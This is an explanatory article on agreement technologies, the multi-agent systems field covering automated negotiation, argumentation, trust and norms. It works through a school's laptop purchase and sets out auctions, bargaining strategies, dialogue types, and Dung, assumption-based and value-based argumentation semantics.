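# Agreement technologies: computational tools for reaching agreement through dialogue and argument

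## What agreement technologies are

Agreement technologies are computer systems in which programs, usually acting for people, work out agreements that every side can accept. The term also covers the methods behind such systems and tools that help people reach agreements themselves. The field grew out of research on multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how several programs with separate aims interact. The standard handbook, *Agreement Technologies* (Ossowski, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2013), defines the field by its central activity, negotiation between autonomous software agents, typically on behalf of humans. In the foreword, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge adds that the parties differ in both their preferences and their beliefs, which makes agreement hard. Compromise can sometimes settle a difference in preferences, but parties whose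 beliefs differ may first have to find out which of them is wrong.

A few terms recur throughout the literature. An *agent* is a program that acts with some autonomy for a person or organisation. It pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions, responds to changes around it and exchanges messages with other agents. A *proposal* is a deal or joint action that one agent puts forward for the others to accept. An *argument* is a claim with the reasons offered for it. For example, "forty laptops at 230 euros each" is a proposal, and "230 euros is fair, because the batteries are three years old" is an argument.

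A *protocol* is the set of public rules that determine who may say what and when, and how the dialogue ends. Each agent has a *strategy*, its private method for choosing among the moves that the protocol allows. In an auction, the rule that every bid must beat the last one is part of the protocol, while each bidder's strategy determines when that bidder drops out.

The call for papers of the International Conference on Agreement Technologies, *AT 2020*, describes the field as one in which an agent may choose whether to fulfil an agreement it has reached, but should do so when its standing agreements create an obligation.

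### The name and the community

Wooldridge coined the term "agreement technologies" in conversations at the 2004 meeting of AAMAS, the main international conference on autonomous agents. Nicholas R. Jennings used it as the title of a keynote talk in 2005. In 2007, as part of a Spanish national project, Carles Sierra of the Spanish research council's artificial intelligence institute named five areas as the field's building blocks. This account comes from Ossowski's preface to the handbook.

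European funding for travel and meetings then helped a research community form around the name. COST, an intergovernmental programme, pays researchers to coordinate work that national funders already support. Its Action IC0801 ran from 2008 to 2012 and brought together about 200 researchers from 25 COST countries, along with eight institutions from seven countries outside the programme. The Action set up a working group for each of the five areas and held two joint workshops a year. Its members wrote the 37-chapter handbook, so the book's picture of a unified field comes from people who were trying to unify it.

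The conference series that followed lasted eight years. The computer science bibliography dblp lists seven meetings under *International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems and Agreement Technologies (AT)*, from Dubrovnik in October 2012 to one in September 2020 that the organisers had planned for Thessaloniki but held online, and none after that. From 2015 the series shared its meetings with EUMAS, the European Conference on Multi-Agent Systems. At the last meeting, the agreement technologies conference accepted 6 papers and EUMAS accepted 32 (Bassiliades, Chalkiadakis and de Jonge, 2020, *Multi-Agent Systems*).

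The work seems to have continued under other names. EUMAS has met every year since, and the *Call For Papers* from EURAMAS, the association behind it, sets the 23rd edition for Malmö in September 2026. EUMAS (2024) invited papers on topics including argumentation, automated negotiation, and agent organisations and institutions, which cover a good part of Sierra's list. AAMAS now has an area for coordination, organisations, institutions, norms and ethics alongside one for generative and agentic AI, according to the notice of the *25th International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS)* from the Cypriot research centre KIOS. These lists show which topics organisers welcome, not how many papers they receive.

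### Software that writes its own agreements

The field's technical idea starts from the observation that ordinary programming already depends on agreements between people. Sierra, Botti and Ossowski describe two kinds in *Agreement Computing* (2011). A programmer and the designer of a programming language share an understanding of what a variable or a loop is without needing to discuss it. In a large project, the project leader and the programmers also agree on how the components will fit together, record this in specifications, and later check the product against them. Both kinds of agreement exist before the program runs, so they are little use on an open network, where components by unrelated programmers interact for the first time and any of them may leave or change its behaviour without notice.

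Sierra and his co-authors want the components to produce the missing agreement themselves. Every interaction would then have two phases. In the first, two components generate an agreement, or perhaps select a ready-made one. The agreement specifies what the exchanged data mean, which constraints each side must respect while computing, what properties the exchanged values must have and which protocol applies. In the second phase, the components carry out the agreement, and they can revise it if they keep working together.

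The paper explains the purpose of such an agreement by comparing it to a data type. If a procedure adds two numbers and another part of the program passes it a person's name, a type-checker reports the error. Similarly, when two components interact for the first time, *agreement-checking* would test during the interaction whether it satisfies the terms they settled. If a seller's agent had agreed to quote prices with tax included and then sent one without tax, the check would catch it.

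The comparison slightly overstates what agreement-checking can do. A type is a property of data held in the machine, whereas a promise to deliver forty working laptops by Friday concerns the world outside it, so a checker can learn of a breach only afterwards, from somebody's report. Sierra and colleagues make a similar concession when they write that a signed agreement gives no total guarantee, since a self-interested agent may break its word if it gains by doing so. Their paper is also a research programme that lists problems others would have to solve, and it contains no implementation or experiment.

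### Five areas and one purchase

Those problems fall under the five headings that Sierra named in 2007. A single purchase shows why a system might need all of them. Suppose a school's agent wants forty refurbished laptops and finds a dealer's agent it has never done business with.

The first difficulty is semantics, or what the words mean. In the school's agent, "reconditioned" includes a new battery, while in the dealer's agent it means wiped and tested. Each agent relies on its own *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of the things it deals with and the relations among them. People can't match all ontologies by hand because there are too many and some are too large, so researchers look for ways to align them automatically.

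Norms are the obligations, permissions and prohibitions that bind the agents from outside, such as a law that gives the school fourteen days to return the goods. *Norms, organizations, and semantics* (Boissier, Colombetti and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes norms from policies, which are rules that an agent adopts for itself. In the paper's example, an agent's policy is to delete its records of a transaction after two years, and a law requires it to keep them for at least one, so the policy complies. The agent can work this out in advance only if it holds the policy as an explicit rule it can reason about, rather than as behaviour implicit in its code.

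Organisations define roles and the order of events. The marketplace might admit only registered dealers, require the bursar's approval above a certain sum, and hold the payment until a courier confirms delivery. Commercial business-process languages can already express such a workflow, but Sierra and colleagues object that these languages fix the workflow in advance and from outside, whereas agents in an open system would have to settle it as part of their agreement.

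The two agents then have to find a deal through argumentation and negotiation. The dealer's agent asks 260 euros a laptop, the school's agent offers 220, and neither moves. The school's agent asks why the price is so high and learns that 45 euros of it pays for a new battery. The school's agent replies that the laptops will stay plugged in at desks in one classroom, so the old batteries are good enough, and the two settle on 215 euros a laptop without new batteries.

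Trust concerns whether the dealer will honour the agreement. Cryptography can largely establish who the dealer is, but not that the laptops will work. A trust model summarises how past agreements turned out, so six dead machines in this delivery would count against the dealer next time. For a first purchase, the school's agent has no such history and must rely on reputation, meaning what others report, and some of them may be the dealer's friends. The marketplace can also use this information to change its norms. If many dealers send dead batteries, for example, it can start requiring a battery test.

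Researchers differ on what the field includes. Bassiliades and colleagues include computational social choice (the computational study of voting and other collective decisions) and the formation of teams and coalitions, alongside argumentation, negotiation and trust. The first two matter when more than two parties have to agree.

### Being in agreement and having an agreement

The two agents have an agreement once they close the sale, though they may still disagree about nearly everything else, including whether 215 euros was a good price. The handbook chapter *Agreements as the grease (not the glue) of society* (Paglieri, 2013) builds on this difference between having an agreement and being in agreement. People are *in agreement* when they independently share an attitude to a state of affairs. They *have an agreement* when they are committed to an action or plan and each acknowledges the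 other's commitment. For example, Adam and Eve are in agreement that Paris is the capital of France, and they have an agreement to spend their honeymoon there, perhaps as a compromise that neither would have picked.

In ordinary usage, being in agreement almost always concerns beliefs, while having an agreement concerns goals and actions. Only the second creates a commitment. Adam can change his mind about a fact without wronging Eve, but he would wrong her by quietly booking a flight to Rome against their agreement. People who share a belief do not have an agreement just because they know they share it. Everyone with normal sight believes that the night sky is full of stars and that everyone else believes it too, but nobody has made a pact about it. On Paglieri's analysis, an agreement also requires choice, meaning that each party could have done otherwise.

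He tests this on three men who each hand over 10,000 dollars. One is under hypnosis, one is held at gunpoint by a robber, and one is paying his son's kidnappers. Paglieri finds it natural to speak of "having an agreement" only in the third case, because that man could have refused, though the consequences would have been terrible. The distinction looks weak, since the man held at gunpoint could also have refused. But Paglieri's broader point still holds that people can have an agreement without sharing a goal or getting fair terms. This is a problem for anyone who would measure such a system by the number of deals it closes.

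A designer's goal also depends on which sense of agreement is meant. Some methods for networked agents bring every agent's internal state to a common value, which is agreement in the first sense. A negotiation system needs only the second. Paglieri warns against producing too much agreement in the first sense. Parties that fail to strike a deal lose the benefits of cooperation, but a group whose members hold different opinions explores more options and is less likely to settle too early on a poor plan. He wants designers to preserve some disagreement in belief and bring about agreement on action when the group has to act.

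### Why argument

People can negotiate without giving reasons. *Agreement Technologies for Conflict Resolution* (Julian, Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues, 2016) describes automated negotiation as an exchange of proposals by software agents on behalf of their users. It treats argumentation as another technology, for dealing with conflicts and inconsistent knowledge. *Agreement Computing* calls its fourth area "negotiation", whereas the COST Action's working group put argumentation first in its title. The field's founders therefore left some doubt about how much argument is needed to reach an agreement.

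The laptop sale shows what reasons can add. If the agents had traded only prices, they would have settled somewhere between 220 and 260 euros or given up, and neither would have learned that the obstacle was a battery the school did not need. The reasons changed what one agent believed about the other's situation, which made possible a deal that neither had proposed. In Paglieri's terms, a little more agreement in belief made an agreement possible. This is consistent with Wooldridge's condition that offers can deal with a difference in preferences, but when the parties' beliefs differ, an offer gives neither side grounds for changing them.

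People can also read and produce reasons. Much of the rest of the field consists of tools for programs, but the handbook's main chapter on argumentation has one part on machine reasoning and another on human reasoning. The same methods can help two software agents close a sale or help a committee that cannot agree on a plan.

Arguing takes time and reveals information. The dealer's agent now has the information that this school can do without new batteries, and may use it when the school asks for a discount next year. The 45 euros may also have been a lie. Whether reasons are worth exchanging therefore depends on what the parties disagree about and what kind of dialogue they are having, and a designer has to settle both before choosing a logic or a protocol.

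## Deciding whether argument is needed and which dialogue fits

Many agreements need no argument. In *Automated Negotiation*, Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001) expected agents that argue to remain a small but important class, because constructing and evaluating arguments adds considerable work to a negotiation. A designer should therefore first consider methods that don't require agents to give reasons.

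### Auctions, bargaining and votes

Suppose the school had found three dealers instead of one, all selling the same laptop in the same condition. It could ask each for a sealed price, buy from the cheapest and pay that dealer the second-lowest price. If the dealers' lowest acceptable prices are 205, 215 and 230 euros, the cheapest dealer wins and receives 215. A dealer's bid determines whether it sells but not how much it receives, so no dealer gains by bidding anything other than its true limit. When the bidders are buyers, economists call this a Vickrey auction. The method needs real competition, bidders who don't collude and know their own limits, and goods that the buyer can describe exactly. Auctions can also cover terms other than price. In a shorter paper also called *Automated Negotiation*, Jennings, Parsons and colleagues report an auction over several attributes that gives the buyer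 an optimal result with little computation.

With one dealer there is no competition, but game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, also covers bargaining between two parties. In the *monotonic concession protocol*, both sides name a deal in each round. If the proposals overlap, they have an agreement. If not, each side either concedes something or repeats itself, and when both repeat themselves the talks end without a deal. The *Zeuthen strategy* tells an agent when to concede. Each side's willingness to risk a breakdown is

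risk = (gain from own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) ÷ gain from own proposal

and the side with the lower figure concedes, because it has more to lose. Take a seller who will accept no less than 200 euros and a buyer who will pay no more than 250. The seller asks 240 and the buyer offers 220. The seller would gain 40 at its own price and 20 at the buyer's, which gives a risk of one half. The buyer would gain 30 or 10, which gives two thirds. So the seller concedes, by just enough to tip the balance, to slightly under 230, and then it is the buyer's turn.

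Two agents that follow this strategy provably reach a *Pareto-optimal* deal, meaning that no other deal would be better for one side without being worse for the other. But Jennings and colleagues point out that an agent can gain by abandoning the strategy at the last step, and that finding the best deal can take an exponential number of calculations in each round. The calculations also require each side to know the other's limit, which a real dealer would hide.

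Heuristic bargaining still uses offers but does without the proof. An agent scores each possible contract on price, delivery, warranty and so on, and uses rules of thumb to choose its next offer. In the model that Jennings and colleagues describe, it can concede a little, or propose a contract that is worth the same to itself but closer to the other side's last offer. When talks stall, it can add or remove an issue. An agent that tried removing the battery might have found the school's laptop deal without hearing any reasons. This isn't guaranteed, and developers have to run simulations to learn how such agents behave. The method is enough when each side can score any contract the other proposes and the deal only has to be good, not the best possible.

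Voting suits a group that must act on one option and can't wait until everyone accepts it. The options have to be on the ballot already, and the members have to be able to rank them and be willing to abide by the result. With a rule for ties, a vote always produces a decision, but it binds the losing side to an option it never accepted. When there are two options, majority rule treats all voters alike and gives nobody a motive to vote against their own preference. With three options, majority preferences can be circular. If one member ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when three or more options can win, any non-random voting rule either lets one voter always decide the result or sometimes gives a voter a better result for voting dishonestly.

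### When reasons can help

All these methods assume that preferences are settled before anyone speaks. The survey *Argumentation-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2004) starts from cases where that assumption fails. An agent may lack the information to compare two deals, or the time to process it. It may not yet have a preference about an unfamiliar product, or its preference may rest on a mistake. If a buyer pays extra for a brand of car because it wrongly believes those cars are safer, it gains nothing for the extra money, and an auction price would reflect the same mistake.

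Preferences can also change during the talks, when an agent learns something new. Rahwan and colleagues imagine an employee whose manager refuses her a large raise, then agrees once she has listed her achievements that year. The parties can redefine the deal as well. A manager who won't raise the salary can bring up working hours and offer to reduce them.

Their fullest example is a labour dispute. Management's agent offers a modified pension plan, and the union's agent rejects it without giving a reason, so management's agent offers a different pension plan. But the union objected to the lack of shorter working hours in the offer, not to the pension plan. If the union's agent had explained this, management's agent would have stopped redesigning pensions and looked for a way to reduce the workload.

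The example supports using feedback more than it supports using argument. The union's agent only has to send one sentence, and management's agent needs no logic to weigh it. Jennings and colleagues call such a reply a *critique*, and a system can allow critiques without supporting debate. Support for debate becomes useful when somebody might dispute the reason, for instance if management replied that hours had already fallen.

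### Six types of dialogue

A designer who does want the agents to exchange reasons still has to decide what kind of conversation they will have. Most of the field relies on a typology that the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe published in 1995. Walton and Macagno (2007) reproduce it in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, and in simplified form it runs:

| Type | Starting situation | Participants' aims | Aim of the dialogue |
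|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One party lacks knowledge that another may have | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge | Spread knowledge and reveal positions |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Find a proof or destroy one | Increase knowledge and agree on it |
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Persuade the other side | Resolve the conflict by verbal means |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Get the most for oneself | Make a deal |
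| Deliberation | A need to act | Influence the outcome | Reach a decision |
| Eristic (quarrelling) | Conflict and antagonism | Strike at the other side and win in front of onlookers | Reach a provisional accommodation |

Dialogue types differ in what participants commit to when they speak. In a persuasion dialogue, someone who makes a claim has to defend it as true. In a negotiation, participants commit to conceding goods or services.

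McBurney and Parsons (2009), in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, object to the table's last column. They argue that only participants have goals, and that a participant may enter a negotiation to delay a deal or to gather information from the others. This matters in practice because a protocol designed for participants who all want a deal will make stalling easy. Walton later added a seventh type of dialogue, discovery, and describes all seven as normative models that real conversations need not match.

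### A dispute that changes type

Real conversations often move between dialogue types. McBurney and Parsons give the example of a purchase that opens with questions about the product, turns into persuasion about how much a feature matters, and ends in haggling. In *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation*, van Veenen and Prakken work through the same car sale twice to show what such a move can change.

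In the version with negotiation only, Paul asks Olga for a car and leaves the brand and price open. He rejects her offer of a Peugeot for 10,000 and then her offer of a Renault with a stereo for 8,000. She then offers an Audi for 10,000 and he accepts, which closes the sale in seven moves.

In the other version, Olga responds to the first rejection by asking why, and the negotiation becomes a persuasion dialogue. Paul says he doesn't want a French car, and a Peugeot is French. When pressed, he says that French cars are unsafe, according to the experts at a car magazine. Olga answers that the magazine is German and that German car magazines are usually biased against French cars. Paul concedes both points but replies that this magazine has a very high reputation, and that such magazines are usually unbiased. Olga asks how he knows about the reputation. He has no good answer, so he withdraws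 his objection to French cars and then his claim against the Peugeot. The negotiation resumes, and Olga may offer a French car again, perhaps a cheaper Peugeot. If Paul had defended his objection successfully, the protocol would have barred her from offering any more French cars.

Van Veenen and Prakken argue that such a detour can improve the outcome, because a buyer who drops a false belief will choose better. Their example doesn't quite show this. Paul gives way because he can't support a premise about a magazine, and Olga, who profits from this, never offers evidence that French cars are safe.

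A system that offered only negotiation would leave Paul's belief unexamined and Olga guessing. On some questions, it could also lead to a dangerous agreement. Walton and Macagno discuss a house contract that calls for concrete foundations without specifying their depth. The contractor proposes two feet, and the owner thinks five is usual. The contractor then says that he gave way on the steel girders, so it is the owner's turn to concede. Splitting the difference at three and a half feet would be a fair trade but could make the house dangerous. The owner instead asks about government standards, the depth of nearby foundations and the earthquake risk. The negotiation pauses for an information-seeking dialogue and can resume once they have the answers.

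If a system offered only persuasion, Paul and Olga could settle whether French cars are safe, but neither could propose a price. *Knowing when to bargain*, by Wells and Reed, describes a couple, Harry and Sally, who each have a decent argument for why the other should do the washing up. Neither persuades the other, but they settle the dispute when Harry offers to wash up if Sally takes the rubbish out. He could not have made that offer while they were only arguing, because the rubbish has no bearing on who ought to wash up.

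Participants can also abuse the freedom to change dialogue type. Walton and Krabbe describe a finance minister caught profiting from tax exemptions. He first argues that the exemptions should stand, then tells his critics that he won't oppose a bill they would benefit from if they don't press for penalties. Walton and Krabbe call this the *fallacy of bargaining*, because he makes an offer when he owes his critics a justification. Wells and Reed's protocol permits a switch to negotiation only after the other side has rejected the request outright. They admit that this doesn't fully prevent the minister's trick, and suggest a stricter rule that would require him to defend his position at least once before making an offer.

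### What arguing costs

After eighteen moves in the version with reasons, Olga and Paul have not yet completed a car sale. Van Veenen and Prakken prove that embedding persuasion never raises the maximum number of negotiation moves needed to reach a given deal, and sometimes lowers it, but their proof doesn't count the persuasion moves. The persuasion can also continue indefinitely, because one side can keep asking why.

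Whether arguing is worth the extra messages depends partly on who else is available. Karunatillake and Jennings, in *Is it worth arguing?*, simulated 75 agents that bought services from one another and incurred penalties for delay. After a refusal, an agent could argue, by learning the seller's reason and trying again, or approach another seller. Arguing cut total penalties by nearly half when each agent knew only one seller of each service. When each agent knew all 25, agents that always argued sent about 51,000 messages and incurred higher penalties than agents that never argued, which sent about 34,000. Trying the other sellers first and arguing only with the last one took about 28,500 messages and led to lower penalties than either strategy. These agents never lied, and their reasons were as simple as "I am booked", so richer arguments would probably take more effort. The case for delaying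 argument applies to choosing a partner. Karunatillake found in his thesis that once two agents are negotiating, arguing early is more efficient than arguing late.

Paglieri and Castelfranchi write in *Why argue?* that arguing takes more time and effort the longer it goes on, while the benefit of persuading someone or closing a deal usually stays the same. Long arguments therefore make more sense in an inquiry, where understanding may keep growing. A failed argument can also leave people worse off than if they had stayed silent, because listeners may take a poor case for a claim as evidence against it.

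Giving reasons also reveals private information. In *Arguing with Confidential Information*, Oren, Norman and Preece assign a penalty to what an agent reveals, and the agent weighs that penalty against the value of winning.

Someone also has to supply the knowledge an agent argues from. An agent that haggles over price can manage with a number, but one that argues about a car's safety needs facts about cars, rules that connect those facts, and exceptions to the rules. In 2001, Jennings and colleagues found virtually no work on how a user could instruct an agent to negotiate. In 2017, *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf* still listed obtaining domain knowledge and preferences among its three major challenges. Language models can take in reasons as ordinary prose, which removes some of the encoding work, but the agent still has to find out what its user wants.

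### A decision procedure

1. If several parties compete over something the designer can specify exactly, use an auction.
2. If a group must choose among fixed options and its members will accept being outvoted, hold a vote.
3. If each side can score any deal, let the agents bargain with offers and counter-offers, and let them say which part of an offer they reject.
4. If the talks stall and another partner is available, try that partner before arguing.
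5. If the obstacle is a missing fact, use information-seeking when one party knows it and inquiry when nobody does. Use persuasion for a disputed claim, and deliberation when the parties share a problem and need a joint plan.
6. Add argument only if a better deal would repay the messages, the disclosure and the encoding. Limit its length, and specify when the agents may change from one type of dialogue to another and how they return.

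## Representing arguments and working out which ones stand

When Paul and Olga turned to persuasion, they exchanged an objection to French cars, an attack on the source of that objection and a defence of the source. A program that takes part in such an exchange must work out which arguments still stand. The usual approach is to build a graph of the arguments and the attacks among them, then apply a rule that picks out the arguments an agent can accept together. Developers traditionally built these graphs by hand. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes recent systems in which a language model builds the graph and a formal solver evaluates it.

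### Dung's argumentation frameworks

Most of the rules for evaluating such a graph build on Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, which defined an *argumentation framework* as a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. Evaluation depends only on these attacks, not on the subject or inner structure of the arguments.

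Dung opens with two people whose countries are at war and who disagree about which government is blocking negotiations. One says that her government can't negotiate with his because his doesn't recognise hers (argument *a*). He replies that her government doesn't recognise his either (argument *b*). Each argument blames the other side, so *a* and *b* attack each other. She then says that his is a terrorist government (argument *c*). If so, her government has a good reason not to recognise it, so *c* attacks *b*.

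Three definitions do most of the work:

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks an argument in it.
- A set *defends* an argument if, whenever something attacks that argument, a member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

Before anyone mentions terrorism, {*a*} is admissible because it contains no conflict and *a* attacks its only attacker, *b*. By the same reasoning, {*b*} is admissible, but {*a*, *b*} is not, because its members attack each other. The empty set is always admissible, since it has nothing to defend.

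Once *c* enters the graph, {*b*} is no longer admissible, because *c* attacks *b* and nothing in the graph attacks *c*. The set {*a*, *c*} is admissible. Dung sums up the idea with the saying that the one who has the last word laughs best. One weakness is that the calculation covers only the arguments somebody has put into the graph. If the man answered that his government has never supported terrorism, *b* would stand again.

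### Grounded, preferred and stable semantics

Several sets can be admissible at once, so an agent needs a *semantics*, a rule for choosing among them. Each set that a semantics selects is an *extension*.

Grounded semantics builds its extension from the bottom up. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds every argument that those defend, and repeats until there is nothing to add. In Dung's notation, F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends, and the grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. With only *a* and *b* in the graph, every argument has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the agent accepts nothing. With *c* added, the steps are

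F(∅) = {*c*}, F({*c*}) = {*a*, *c*}, F({*a*, *c*}) = {*a*, *c*}

and the process stops.

Preferred semantics selects the admissible sets that no larger admissible set contains. Stable semantics requires a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, so no argument is left undecided.

| Semantics | With *a* and *b* only | With *c* added | Worst-case cost of checking one argument |
|---|---|---|---|
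| Grounded | Nothing | {*a*, *c*} | Polynomial time |
| Preferred | {*a*} and {*b*} | {*a*, *c*} | In at least one extension: NP-complete. In every extension: harder still (Π₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Stable | {*a*} and {*b*} | {*a*, *c*} | In at least one extension: NP-complete. In every extension: coNP-complete |

Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension. Every stable extension is also preferred, but some frameworks have no stable extension. Dung's smallest example is a single argument that attacks itself. Its only preferred extension is the empty set, which isn't stable because it doesn't attack the argument outside it. Many researchers at the time thought that a knowledge base with no stable extension must contain a mistake. Dung disagreed, and used a version of the stable marriage problem, in which people look for partners that neither side would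 leave, to show that such cases can be meaningful.

The complexity results in the table matter for large disputes. A program can find the grounded extension in time roughly proportional to the number of arguments and attacks. For an NP-complete problem, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method of finding one avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Testing whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension is harder, because even checking a proposed counterexample requires showing that no larger admissible set contains it. There can also be many preferred extensions. Ten separate pairs of arguments like *a* and *b* produce 1,024 of them, and one empty grounded extension. Solvers are often much faster than the worst case, but an agent with a deadline can't rely on that.

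### Caution when an agreement depends on the result

An agent faced with several extensions can be *sceptical* and accept only the arguments that appear in all of them, or *credulous* and accept any argument that appears in at least one.

Suppose *a* is "the batteries work, because the dealer tested them" and *b* is "the batteries are dead, because reviewers say so". If both agents are credulous, the dealer's agent can adopt {*a*} and ask for the full price, while the school's agent adopts {*b*} and demands a discount. Both choices are allowed, so the dispute remains unresolved. Two agents that share a graph and use grounded semantics always accept the same arguments, but here they accept neither *a* nor *b*. That seems the better result for disputed facts, especially if the school has to pay before it sees the laptops.

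Toni's *Argumentative agents* also links argumentation to decision theory, through an agent that must choose between options on incomplete and contradictory information. Each preferred extension describes one way the facts might turn out. A sceptical agent counts only the goals an option achieves in every extension. This gives the same ranking as the *minimax* rule, which compares options by their worst outcomes. For example, suppose a cheap dealer's laptop batteries work in one extension but not in another, while an expensive dealer's work in both. The cheap dealer guarantees only a low price, and the expensive one only working batteries. If the school gives more weight to working batteries, its sceptical agent buys from the expensive dealer. A credulous agent could pick the extension in which the cheap laptops also work and buy those.

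Caution is less useful when the arguments concern what to do. If *a* is "buy from the dealer in Leeds" and *b* is "buy from the dealer in Cardiff", and the two are equally good, a sceptical agent never buys anything. Each extension is a coherent plan, so the agent can choose either. A reasonable design would therefore use sceptical reasoning to establish the facts and credulous reasoning to choose among the plans those facts allow.

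Grounded semantics can also be more cautious than a sceptical reading of preferred semantics. Suppose the dealer's website lists forty laptops in stock. One clerk says that a school in York bought them all yesterday, and another says that a college in Hull did. Their arguments attack each other, and both attack the claim that the laptops are in stock. Every preferred extension includes one clerk's argument, and with it the conclusion that the school that wants laptops should look elsewhere. The grounded extension is empty, because every argument has an attacker. The conclusion survives whichever clerk is right, which researchers call *floating reinstatement*. Whether to trust it is debatable, since a clerk who is wrong about the buyer may also be wrong about the sale.

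All the agents should use the same semantics, whichever one the designer chooses. *Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025) gives an example in which three agents share one graph but disagree about which arguments to accept. The graph contains *a*, *b*, *c* and two arguments that attack themselves. The agent with grounded semantics accepts nothing, the agent with preferred semantics accepts {*b*, *c*}, and the agent with *stage* semantics accepts {*a*, *b*, *c*}. Stage semantics does not require sets to defend their members. It selects conflict-free sets that, together with the arguments they attack, cover as much of the graph as possible.

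### Building arguments from rules and assumptions

Dung's definitions start from a finished graph. In a real negotiation, an agent has to use facts and rules of thumb to work out which arguments exist and which attack each other.

In *assumption-based argumentation*, an agent marks some sentences as assumptions that others may challenge. *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014) defines such a framework by four components: a language, a set of rules, a set of assumptions, and for each assumption one or more *contraries*, which are sentences that count against it. In an example from Toni, the assumption is "it will rain" and its contrary is "the sky is clear". An argument is a chain of rules that leads from assumptions to a claim. One argument attacks another if its claim is a contrary of one of the other's assumptions.

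The battery dispute fits a pattern that Fan and Toni use:

- Assumptions: the dealer's test is reliable; the reviews are genuine.
- Rule: if the dealer's test is reliable, the batteries work.
- Rule: if the reviews are genuine and report dead batteries, the batteries are dead.
- Fact: the reviews report dead batteries.
- Contraries: "the batteries are dead" counts against the reliability of the test, and "the batteries work" counts against the reviews.

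A program uses this to build one argument that the batteries work, based on the test, and another that they are dead, based on the reviews. Each claim is a contrary of the other argument's assumption, so the two attack each other as *a* and *b* do. If the school then learns that a rival dealer wrote the reviews, and the framework lists this as another contrary of "the reviews are genuine", the program can build a third argument. This one rests on no assumption, so nothing can attack it, and it has the same role as *c*.

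A program can test a claim by building a *dispute tree*, an imaginary debate between a proponent and an opponent. The opponent raises every attack on each of the proponent's arguments, and the proponent must answer each one. In the original battery dispute, the proponent cites the test, the opponent cites the reviews, the proponent cites the test again, and so on without end. The claim is admissible because the proponent always has an answer and never attacks their own assumptions. Grounded semantics also requires the tree to be finite. Once the proponent can answer that a rival wrote the reviews, the opponent has no reply, so the tree is finite.

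*ASPIC+*, the other widely used system, allows more kinds of attack. According to the summary by Prakken, in *On Validating Theories of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, an ASPIC+ argument chains together two kinds of rules. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion, while a *defeasible* rule has exceptions. For example, an agent might argue from the premise "the dealer's test passed the batteries" and the defeasible rule "batteries that pass a test usually work" to the conclusion that these batteries work. An opponent can attack the argument in three places:

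- *Undermining* attacks a premise: the dealer never ran the test, because the certificate is a forgery.
- *Rebutting* attacks the conclusion of a defeasible rule: the batteries are dead, because the school tried six and none worked.
- *Undercutting* attacks the step between them: the tester left the laptops plugged in, so a pass shows nothing about the batteries.

The undercutting argument removes a reason to think the batteries work, without giving any reason to think they are dead. An attack on one step also affects every larger argument that contains that step, so an agent that had argued from working batteries to a fair price would lose that argument too.

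ASPIC+ then uses preferences to decide which attacks succeed. If the agent trusts the school's own trial more than the dealer's certificate, the rebuttal succeeds and the certificate fails as a reply to it. The successful attacks form an ordinary Dung framework, which any of the semantics above can evaluate. Fan and Toni note that ASPIC+ can reproduce assumption-based argumentation as a special case. Assumption-based argumentation, the simpler system, may be enough when a developer can express every weak point as an assumption, but ASPIC+ is more convenient when exceptions and preferences matter.

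The structure also helps prevent arbitrary models. Prakken warns that people are likely to produce one if they translate a conversation directly into arguments and arrows without a theory of what makes one argument attack another. With explicit rules, the attacks follow from definitions that anyone can check.

### Values and audiences

Two people can agree on every fact and every attack and still accept different arguments. Trevor Bench-Capon's *value-based argumentation frameworks*, introduced in the early 2000s, represent such disagreements. Each argument promotes a value, such as low cost or safety. An *audience* is one participant's ranking of the values. An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience places the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. The program deletes the failed attacks and applies an ordinary semantics to what remains.

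Kampik and Nieves work through a graph of four arguments, which they leave as letters. As part of the school's purchase, the arguments might be:

- *a*: Buy refurbished laptops, because they cost less. (Value: low cost)
- *b*: Buy new laptops, because they last longer. (Value: durability)
- *c*: Don't buy new laptops, because they would arrive after term starts and disrupt lessons. (Value: teaching time)
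- *d*: A delivery after term starts is better, because it spares the staff a rush in August. (Value: staff time)

Arguments *a* and *b* attack each other, *c* attacks *b*, and *d* attacks *c*. The bursar ranks low cost above durability, so *b*'s attack on *a* fails. For her, *d* defeats *c*, *a* defeats *b*, and the preferred extension is {*a*, *d*}. The head of computing ranks durability above low cost, so for him *a*'s attack on *b* fails. He also accepts that *d* defeats *c*, which leaves nothing to defeat *b*, so his preferred extension is {*b*, *d*}. The bursar wants refurbished laptops and the head of computing wants new ones, though both reasoned correctly from the same graph.

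A deputy head who ranks teaching time above staff time, and has no view on cost and durability, reaches the extension {*a*, *c*, *d*}. The attack from *d* on *c* fails for her, so she accepts both. Her extension would not be conflict-free in the original graph. Accepting both makes sense if she regards the August rush as a real drawback that matters less than lost lessons.

More facts about laptops would help the bursar and the head of computing only if those facts added new arguments to the graph. The framework shows that they can at least agree on the delivery date, because nothing attacks argument *d* and so every audience accepts it. It also shows that their remaining dispute is over one pair of values. Such frameworks are especially useful for arguments about actions, where the parties often want different things from the same plan.

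### Support and numerical strength

In all these frameworks, one argument can help another only by attacking its attackers. People often give several reasons for the same claim, so *bipolar* frameworks add a second relation, support.

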